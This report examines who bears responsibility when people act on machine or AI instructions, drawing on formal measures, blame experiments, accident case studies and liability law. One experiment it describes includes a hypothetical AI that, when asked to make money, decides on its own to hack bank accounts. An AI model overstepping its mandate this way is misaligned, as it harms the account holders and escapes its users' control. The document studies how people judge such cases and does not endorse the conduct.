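
Suppose a machine issues "open" and "close" equally often. If the executor always complies, the instruction determines the action, so her score is 0. If she does the opposite at random one time in ten, there is a 90 per cent chance of the instructed action and a 10 per cent chance of the other. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Dividing this by the 1 bit of uncertainty before the instruction gives a score of about 0.47.

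| What the executor does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always complies | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |
| Departs at random one time in ten | 0.47 |
| Departs only from wrong instructions, which are one in ten | 0.47 |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 |

The fourth executor catches every error and follows every correct instruction, yet she scores the same as someone who departs from the instructions at random, assuming that both instructions are wrong equally often. If the machine improves until only 2 per cent of its instructions are wrong, a perfect checker's score falls to 0.14. The person who always does the opposite of what she is instructed scores 0, although she disobeys every correct instruction. So the formula measures how unpredictable people's actions are given the machine's output, not how well they check that output or how much blame they deserve.

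Douer and Meyer assume that there is "no internal noise" in the combined system, so their formula attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human, with no separate term for slips and whims. When they apply the model to automated weapons, they also assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, which rules out random departures. Under these assumptions, the score rises with the operator's ability and falls with the machine's. In their example, it drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects.

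Designers could use such a result to discover that an operator who formally makes every decision contributes almost nothing. It is less useful for describing real people, who don't always use machines well. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked people to classify items with the help of an automated system. In one condition, the participants were poor at the task and the system was much better. The best use of it would have given them a responsibility score of 12 per cent, but they scored 43 per cent because they overestimated their own ability and relied on the system too little. They did have a larger causal share in the results, but that included the extra mistakes, so a high score does not necessarily mean good human oversight.

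### Whether a single action was reasonable

The formula also describes an average over many decisions, so it can't determine anyone's responsibility for one afternoon at valve 12. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore add two measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person and how much from the machine. The other scores how reasonable the action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action:

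e^(value of the chosen action) / e^(value of the best action)

In their example, a warning system reports a problem, but what the person sees strongly suggests there isn't one. Together, the evidence gives only an 8 per cent chance that the problem is real. Ignoring the warning has an expected value of 7.6 points and acting on it −8.4, so the person ignores it. The problem turns out to be real, resulting in a loss of 20 points. The decision still scores 1, the maximum, because it was the best choice on the evidence. Acting on the warning would have scored almost 0.

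This partly solves the problem of random departures, since someone who refuses a well-supported instruction on a whim now gets a low score. But the score depends on the units used for the payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs by ten would not change the situation, but it would raise the score for acting on the warning from almost 0 to 0.20. The method needs a rule for choosing the scale before anyone can compare scores across cases.

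The measure is also too lenient on Ben. Douer and Meyer judge an action by the information the person had when deciding, and Ben had only the message. If messages are right 98 per cent of the time and leaks are dangerous, closing the valve without looking scores 1. His mistake was failing to get more information, which the measure leaves out.

### How close each person came to stopping the harm

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a different idea, based on whether an act was decisive. An act is decisive if the outcome would not have happened without it. A person's degree of responsibility is

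1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the act decisive. An act that didn't cause the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and scores 1.

Suppose two people check an instruction, either can block it, and both let it through. Either one's refusal would have prevented the harm, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If blocking the instruction had required both to refuse, one checker would have had to change their decision before the other's became decisive, so each would score 1/2.

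The scores therefore do not have to add up to a fixed total. In the antibiotic overdose, the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse would each score 1 if any one of them could have kept the tablets from the boy by refusing. Adding a fourth person with the same power would not lower anyone's score. This fits the judge's view in the Überlingen trial that the managers could not excuse themselves by pointing to others who might have prevented the collision. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the model also predicts fairly well how people assign responsibility within groups.

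But the pharmacist had more expertise than the nurse, and an equal score doesn't reflect that. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving different weights to different contributions. They imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say each person scores 1/2 without weights. By their definition, however, each should score 1, since the porch would have held if either had stayed away. Weights would not change these scores, because under their formula a decisive act scores 1 whatever its weight.

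Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. They define a separate degree of blame to account for what people knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations that the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

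Expecting a colleague to check the same instructions lowers a checker's blame but not her responsibility. Suppose she believes that 2 per cent of instructions are wrong and that her colleague misses 65 per cent of the wrong ones. On those beliefs, her approval leads to harm 1.3 per cent of the time, so her blame is 0.013, compared with 0.02 if she were the only checker. This result seems right if the colleague really does check, but two people who each count on the other could both end up with very little blame for an error that neither looked for.

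The result also depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given what he believed, but high given what he would have believed if he had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use, and they note that legal theories differ on this.

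The choice changes how the three technicians rank. Suppose each believes that 2 per cent of messages are wrong, and that closing the valve on a wrong message always burns somebody. Carla's slightly high reading raises her estimate of the chance that her message is wrong to about 9 per cent. If Ben had looked at his thermometer, he would have seen a reading a thousand times as common with a wrong message as with a correct one.

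| Technician | Blame, given actual beliefs | Blame, given the beliefs each should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who could not check | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ben, who did not look | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Carla, who looked and complied | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If we judge them by what they actually believed, Carla is the most to blame, because she took the trouble to look. Judging them by what they should have believed gives the much more plausible result that Ben is far more to blame.

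Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and alternatives, which they consider necessary for moral judgements. Carla's blame is therefore 0.09 whether refusing would have meant making a one-minute phone call or letting a real leak spread through the plant, even though she should have called in the first case and may have been right to close the valve in the second.

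## Who feels responsible and who gets blamed

People rarely use a formula to decide who is to blame for an accident. The technician at valve 12 will have some sense of how responsible she is. Her colleagues, her employer and perhaps a jury will also judge her, and may be harsher or kinder than she is to herself. How responsible she feels may affect how she treats the next message, and other people's judgments may decide whether she keeps her job. Psychologists have measured both feelings of responsibility and judgments of blame, mostly using imaginary accidents.

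### One action left on the screen

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 people watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. In each video, the drone flew itself until a problem arose, such as bad weather, and participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one. A safe action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

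People who had only one action available felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions, so it depended much more on having a choice than on the number of options.

Participants with one action apparently felt less responsible, but ratings of the developer's responsibility did not depend on how many actions participants had. It is less clear whether the number of actions affected how much responsibility they assigned to the AI. The abstract reports no change, but the results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

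Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but people who had six possible actions felt more responsible for it than people who had one, perhaps because they seemed to have had a choice. They may also have been thinking of earlier flights, in which people with more options made more mistakes. If the appearance of choice explains the difference, a deployer could make workers feel responsible just by adding a second, useless button. Faas and colleagues warn designers against doing this.

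Restricting the choice improved people's decisions only when a single action was left. Cutting six actions to two made no significant difference, even though it should help anyone who is guessing, possibly because the AI removed the worst actions first and people might have avoided those anyway. With one action left, participants did better because the AI was right in the first nine flights and they rejected its action in only 22 of about 700 decisions. This design produced the best decisions but left people feeling least responsible, and Faas and colleagues question whether such a system should need a human overseer at all.

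These participants selected an action for the drone to perform, so they were closer to approvers than executors. Someone who turns a wheel by hand might feel more responsible, even with only one instruction to follow. A real injury would also presumably weigh on people more than a simulated crash.

### Loan officers with an AI colleague

Other people may still hold the executor responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a team that processed loan applications at a bank, made up of one person and either an AI system or a second person. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, but the researchers left it unclear which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher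 numbers meant more responsibility for the person.

| Mistake | Who the person was | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (Study 1) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client information (Study 2) | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (Study 2) | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay (Study 3) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
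| Discrimination (Study 4) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Discrimination (Study 4) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Participants held a person about 7 to 14 points more responsible when their teammate was an AI rather than another person. The upper figure is probably nearer 13, because Nyilasy and colleagues report two averages for the falsified information, and the lower one fits their statistical model better. The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsification. Participants also held an employee called Jo more responsible than they held themselves for the same mistake, whether the teammate was an AI or a person. Someone who carries out a procedure may therefore feel less to blame than onlookers think she is, even when no AI is involved.

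Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less autonomous because it works within limits that others have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In Study 2, participants rated the person as about 18 points more autonomous in a team with an AI than in a team with another person. In the researchers' analysis, this difference accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility. Neither feeling threatened by the AI nor believing that it had less of a mind explained the effect. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen their autonomy ratings to justify their earlier answers.

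The averages also hide disagreement. For the falsified information, the answers were about twice as spread out when the partner was an AI, with some people blaming the human heavily and others blaming the machine. Participants couldn't use the scale to blame the bank or the developer, so anyone who thought a computer program can't be responsible for anything had to put the responsibility on the human.

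These results may not carry over to someone who followed an explicit instruction. The loan stories leave open who made the mistake, but in the plant everybody can find out that the program chose the step and the technician carried it out. If people assign responsibility to whoever seems more autonomous, knowing this should lead them to blame her less, because she was working within narrow limits. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse when the humans are "procedurally constrained", but they haven't tested this.

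### When the AI gives the order

Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested explicit instructions in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, though the instruction was to commit a crime. British and American participants read about a person and an AI whose actions led to bank accounts being hacked, and gave each a separate blame rating from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
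|---|---|---|
| The AI instructs the human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI instructs the human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |
| The human instructs the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human instructs the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |

People blamed the AI more than twice as much when it specified the hacking as when it only asked for money. But they blamed the human who carried out the hacking only 7 points less, so they evidently didn't think the AI's guilt did much to excuse the human.

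That is a reasonable judgement about someone who knowingly robs a bank's customers, but an instruction to close a valve isn't obviously wrong. So "the machine told me to" is probably a poor excuse for an obvious wrong, but this experiment can't show how well the excuse works for an honest mistake.

### Jurors and doctors who disagree with an AI

Mock-juror experiments come closer to testing how people judge honest mistakes. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who remained after exclusions, mainly for failing comprehension checks. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer in a hospital that routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500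 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German adults and 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

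| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

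In a 2020 study, a doctor who agreed with the AI scored 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice, whichever dose it was. That difference was nearly twice the 0.68 points a doctor gained by following normal medical practice and giving the standard dose.

In 2023, agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points among US adults, about a third as much as three years earlier. The earlier pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but it would give a doctor much less protection. Attitudes to AI may have changed in those three years, although the two teams also used different recruitment companies and slightly different wording.

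A doctor who receives standard advice therefore looks most reasonable if she follows it. If the advice is unusual, following and rejecting it look about equally reasonable, because she gets credit either for following advice or for giving standard care, but not for both. "About equally" is loose, though, since both teams would have counted a difference of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. In 2020, following the advice had a small but significant advantage.

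Radiologists face a similar penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case of bleeding in the brain, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when the researchers mentioned no AI. This fell only to 50 per cent if an AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly 75 per cent if the AI had found it.

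Telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. In the case where the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, suspects that people otherwise tend to think AI gets everything right.

Blame also depends on the order of work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 study of 282 mock jurors by some of the same researchers. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a bleed on a brain scan, but the radiologist missed it. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result. That fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked once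 before seeing the result and again afterwards.

Participants may have rewarded the extra effort, the independent first opinion, or both. Either way, writing down a diagnosis before seeing the program's message might also protect technicians from blame, if they have time.

These experiments suggest that following a machine best protects people from blame when its instruction matches what a competent colleague would have done. Closing a valve after a reported leak probably qualifies. An unfamiliar step from a language model is more like the unusual dose, where neither obeying nor refusing is clearly safer. However, the participants read a short case alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with each other. Doctors are also free to reject advice, so people may expect more independent judgement from them than from a technician who has to obey.

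Grayson Baird, another of the radiology researchers, says the penalty for disagreeing with the AI pushes radiologists to go along with it, and patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

### The moral crumple zone

Mock jurors are given the facts, but after a real accident the public first hears an incomplete account, often from the organisation that ran the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people then tend to blame the nearest human operator. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

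Elish's main aviation case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the aircraft. One of the pilots wrongly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The pilots had enough height to recover, but they never worked out what was happening.

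The design made this harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. At one point the wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots' confusion. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also blames the way authorities certify autopilots. Under the standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This autopilot had not malfunctioned by that definition, so the failure could only be attributed to the crew.

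Elish finds the same pattern in accidents on the ground. At Three Mile Island, the operators turned off cooling pumps because a misleading display made them think there was too much water. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off.

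I think Elish is right that people often judge operators by what they did in the last few minutes and overlook decisions others made years earlier. But a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish doesn't claim that it always does. The operators in these cases were also supervising automation or taking over from it, and none of them caused harm by following a machine's instructions.

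Elish offers the closest case in the article as a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine would deliver radiation but display an error, so the technician would believe the patient had received nothing and give another dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who complained of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the problem to the manufacturer.

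Blame can also shift years after it has settled. In May 2026, nearly 14 years after the news reports that concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447, reversing a 2023 acquittal. *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (Dawn, 2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to Airways, the court thought they could have prevented the crash by acting sooner on the icing and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026), so the verdict may not stand.

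### When people blame the machine

Several experiments found the opposite pattern from Elish's accidents. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) asked 321 people about everyday decisions that a person and an AI had made together, and overall they assigned more of the responsibility to the AI. PsyPost describes a study in which people read about a driver whose car crashed while an AI assistant was either active or inactive. They rated the driver as less responsible, and the assistant as more responsible, when the assistant was active. How the assistant gave its advice made no significant difference. People also tend to blame an AI more when it seems to have a human-like mind, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*.

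Much of the disagreement disappears if people mainly blame whoever broke a rule. Meier, Wylie and Laham tested this in *Who's to Blame?*, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in three studies with 628 people. Participants put more blame on whichever party had violated a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

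This fits the hacking stories in which only one party chose to hack, since that party got most of the blame. It also fits the mock jurors, who were most lenient toward doctors who had followed both normal practice and their hospital's system. In the loan studies, nobody could tell who had broken the rule, so participants may have judged by who seemed freer to choose.

This explanation doesn't fit every result. When one party instructed the other to hack accounts, both broke the law, and people blamed the human more whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. The results from Brailsford and colleagues also fit poorly, because their participants were judging shared decisions too but leaned towards blaming the machine. Perhaps an everyday assistant looks more like the decision-maker than a bank's loan software does, but I don't know of a study that compares them directly.

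The results also depend on whom participants are able to blame. Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or run them and ignored the results. Participants then rated the human user as less causally responsible, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed their view of the AI. They rated the developer as highly causally responsible in both versions. A study that offers only a human and a machine to blame may therefore exaggerate how much people want to blame the human, and news reports that mention only the operator could have the same effect.

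Whether people blame the technician may depend largely on what they learn first. If they first hear that a worker shut off the cooling water to a running reactor, she looks like the one who broke a rule. If they first hear that a faulty meter led the company's program to send her a false instruction, and that she had two minutes to obey it, they will probably look for someone to blame at the plant or the software company. Researchers could test this by describing the same accident with the facts in a different order, and by varying whether there was a thermometer beside the valve. They would also need to let participants blame the plant's managers and the developer.

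## How the law divides liability

A court decides only the claims that somebody brings, and the claimant has to prove specific things about each defendant. Suppose the steam at the plant burned Dan, a colleague of the technician. Dan could try to sue the technician, the company that runs the plant, or the software company. The rules vary by jurisdiction, and a claim that would succeed in England may not be possible in California.

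### Suing the technician

Dan would have to show that the technician was negligent, meaning that she owed him a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person in her position would have done, and thereby caused his burns. Few courts would doubt that she owed a duty to someone working near the reactor. The dispute would be over the standard of care, which doesn't depend on whether she meant well.

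American judges sometimes explain the standard with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without the precaution, and L is the size of the loss. The formula can be applied to three people. Ana had no way to check her message, Ben didn't look at his thermometer, and Carla saw a slightly high reading and closed the valve anyway. Suppose 2 per cent of messages are wrong, obeying a wrong one always causes a burn that costs $100,000, and ignoring a real leak causes $10,000 of damage.

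| Technician | Precaution left out | B | P × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refusing to close the valve | $9,800 | $2,000 |
| Ben | Looking at the thermometer | About $1 of working time | $2,000 |
| Carla | Refusing to close the valve | About $9,100 | About $9,300 |
| Carla | Phoning the control room | A few dollars | About $9,300 |

Ben was negligent, but Ana was not. Carla's decision to close the valve is borderline, but she was negligent not to phone first if the control room could have told her that the reactor was running. Such figures are rarely available in real cases, and juries usually hear only about reasonable care.

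The law holds a professional to the standard of a competent member of the profession. Under the English test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what she did as proper. Judges have since reserved the right to reject a practice that has no logical basis. Following a program is therefore easier to defend once competent colleagues routinely follow it too.

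Failing to use a machine can also be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A hospital that refused to use a reliable program for catching overdoses might be held liable for the same reason.

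In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through eight combinations of AI advice, a doctor's response and the outcome. They expected the doctor to be liable in only two, where she harmed a patient by following unusual advice or by rejecting advice to give standard care. Doctors are therefore legally safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, even where its unusual advice is better. The mock jurors in the experiment by Tobia and colleagues were more forgiving of doctors who followed unusual advice, so the legal risk may be smaller than doctors fear.

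Following a program's instructions is not a complete defence to negligence. But a court judges the technician's conduct in her circumstances, including the two-minute limit and an employer who disciplines people for ignoring messages.

Dan may not be able to sue her. In Germany, statutory accident insurance would pay him, and he generally couldn't sue a colleague who hadn't injured him on purpose. Workers' compensation laws in most American states protect colleagues similarly. In England he could sue her, but he would normally sue the employer instead, because the employer has insurance.

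Under English law, the insurers of the technician's employer could pay the injured person and then recover the money from her. This happened in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), after a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same firm. Parliament never abolished the rule, but British insurers later agreed not to use it except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, so the technician is unlikely to face such a claim.

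### The employer's own duty

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, so Dan first has to show that the technician did something wrong. If she was as blameless as Ana, her employer is not vicariously liable.

Dan also can't treat the program as a negligent employee, because it isn't a legal person. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that responsibility belongs to the people or companies that use such agents, because the agents lack intentions. In practice, Dan has to find a person or company that was careless in choosing, setting up or relying on the program.

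That shouldn't be hard here, because an employer also has a duty of its own to provide a safe system of work. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1937), mine machinery crushed a worker on his way out of the pit. The company argued that it had left safety to a qualified manager. The House of Lords held that it remained responsible however competent the manager was. An employer that relies on a program it bought surely remains responsible too. Dan could point to the two-minute limit and the lack of any way to see the reactor's temperature, whether or not the technician was at fault.

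A British statute of 1969 goes further by also treating the employer as negligent if a defect in work equipment injures an employee and somebody else was at fault for the defect. The flow meter is certainly equipment, but Dan would have to show that someone, such as its manufacturer, was to blame for the drift. It is less clear that a program counts as equipment.

In most of the United States, Dan would receive workers' compensation without proving fault, but in exchange he generally couldn't sue his employer. Compensation typically covers medical costs and part of lost wages, but not pain. To recover more, he would have to sue someone other than his employer, which gives him a strong reason to sue the software company even if the plant's managers were more careless.

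### Contractors who follow instructions

The plant might instead hire the technician as an independent contractor. In England and the United States, whoever hires a contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, largely because the contractor decides how to do the job. That reason no longer applies if a program dictates every step.

Under section 410 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, someone who hires a contractor is liable for harm the contractor causes by following the hirer's negligently given directions, as though the hirer had acted in person. A company that sends its contractors instructions from a program it never tested has arguably given directions negligently, although the drafters were presumably thinking of directions from a human.

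A court may also decide that the contractor wasn't independent. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers, partly because of how closely Uber controlled their work through its app. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to introduce a presumption of employment for people whose work a digital platform directs and controls. Both concern rights such as pay and holidays, so they don't determine who pays for an injury, though the same evidence of control would help Dan. Marketplaces where AI agents hire people write their own terms about risk, but their contracts with workers can't take away the rights of anyone else the worker injures.

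### Whether a procedure is a product

Dan has a good negligence claim against the software company, whose manager knew that the program never checked whether a reactor was running. The company might reply that the technician closed the valve. A later act by another person can break the chain of causation, but usually not when the defendant should have expected that act, and the company built its program to make technicians close valves. The company would have a better argument if the technician had seen the reactor overheating and closed the valve anyway.

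Most developers aren't so obviously careless, and product liability can help a claimant who can't prove carelessness. The claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. American courts distinguish defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Dan would probably call the missing reactor check a design defect, since a safer design was available and cheap. Many states judge designs and warnings by whether they were reasonable, so these claims can resemble negligence claims.

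Courts have disagreed about whether written instructions count as a product. In 1973 a cargo jet hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing all six people aboard. The plaintiffs sued Jeppesen, which had turned the government's landing procedure for the Cold Bay airport into a chart. Jeppesen argued that its chart showed the procedure correctly and that any defect was the government's, but a federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the company in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985).

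The same court reached a different result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but they compared an aeronautical chart to a compass because both are technical tools. They suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

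The EU's Court of Justice decided a case similar to the mushroom case in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A message to close valve 12 resembles a chart more than a newspaper column. The program calculates it from instrument readings for immediate use, and the technician isn't supposed to treat it as one opinion among several. A language model's answer to a general question about cooling systems is closer to the encyclopedia. Repair steps that the same model writes for one particular machine fall between the two, and few courts have ruled on anything like them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot where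 they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Dan would do better to base his claim on the missing check and say as little as possible about the wording of the message.

### A warning that goes to a professional

A manufacturer must normally warn the people its product may hurt. Drug companies are a long-standing exception in the United States. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor generally doesn't have to warn the patient too. The doctor knows the patient, can understand a technical warning, and decides whether the risk is worth taking.

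The developer of a program that recommends drug doses could use the same argument. If the developer warned doctors that the program sometimes confuses milligrams with milligrams per kilogram, an injured patient might have no claim for failure to warn. The patient could still argue that the design was defective, since a warning doesn't excuse every dangerous feature that the developer could easily have removed.

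The shield makes sense only if the professional can act on the warning. A doctor worn down by hundreds of alerts is a poor intermediary, and a nurse who sees only the final number of tablets isn't one. The rule rests on much the same hope as the FDA's independent-review test, that a clinician who has the relevant information will use it.

American courts apply a related rule about sophisticated intermediaries to industrial products. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty by warning a knowledgeable buyer, if it reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. Under this rule, a supplier to the plant would need good grounds to think that the managers would warn their technicians. The software company gave no warning, so it could rely on this rule only if the plant already knew about the flaw.

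### New product rules in Europe

The legal position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU's AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for products listed in Annex I | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
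| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, software is a product, whether it comes on a disk or runs on a remote server. A program a plant installed in 2025 stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so lawyers can still argue about whether a generated procedure is part of the software or information that it delivers.

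If Dan sued under the directive, a court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and could presume that the program was defective if the developer refused. If technical complexity made the case excessively difficult to prove, the court could also presume a defect or a causal link that he had shown to be likely. Developers keep some defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

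Under another provision, which matters a lot when a person carries out the steps, a developer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. Suppose Dan's losses come to €200,000, and a court finds the plant 60 per cent to blame and the developer 40 per cent. The developer owes Dan the full €200,000 and can try to recover some of it from the plant under national law. In some American states, the developer would owe only its 40 per cent, even though workers' compensation law prevents Dan from suing the plant for the rest.

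The proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have applied to fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, treat the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulating AI.

But its loss probably makes little difference to Dan. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI only gave information or advice and a human then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that the harm in such cases is easy to trace to a human act. Here it can be traced to the turning of the wheel, but that doesn't help explain why the program sent the message. The exclusion would also have depended on whether a technician with two minutes and no thermometer had made any "assessment".

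### Automation bias in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems and mostly leaves compensation to other laws. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems (roughly, the companies this report calls developers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

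In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that Article 14 puts the duty concerning automation bias only on providers, although deployers control many of its causes. A provider controls the screen and the instructions for use, but not how tired the staff are, how many messages they receive, or whether anyone punishes them for asking questions.

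According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The wording of this duty doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also raise awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet had to decide on it.

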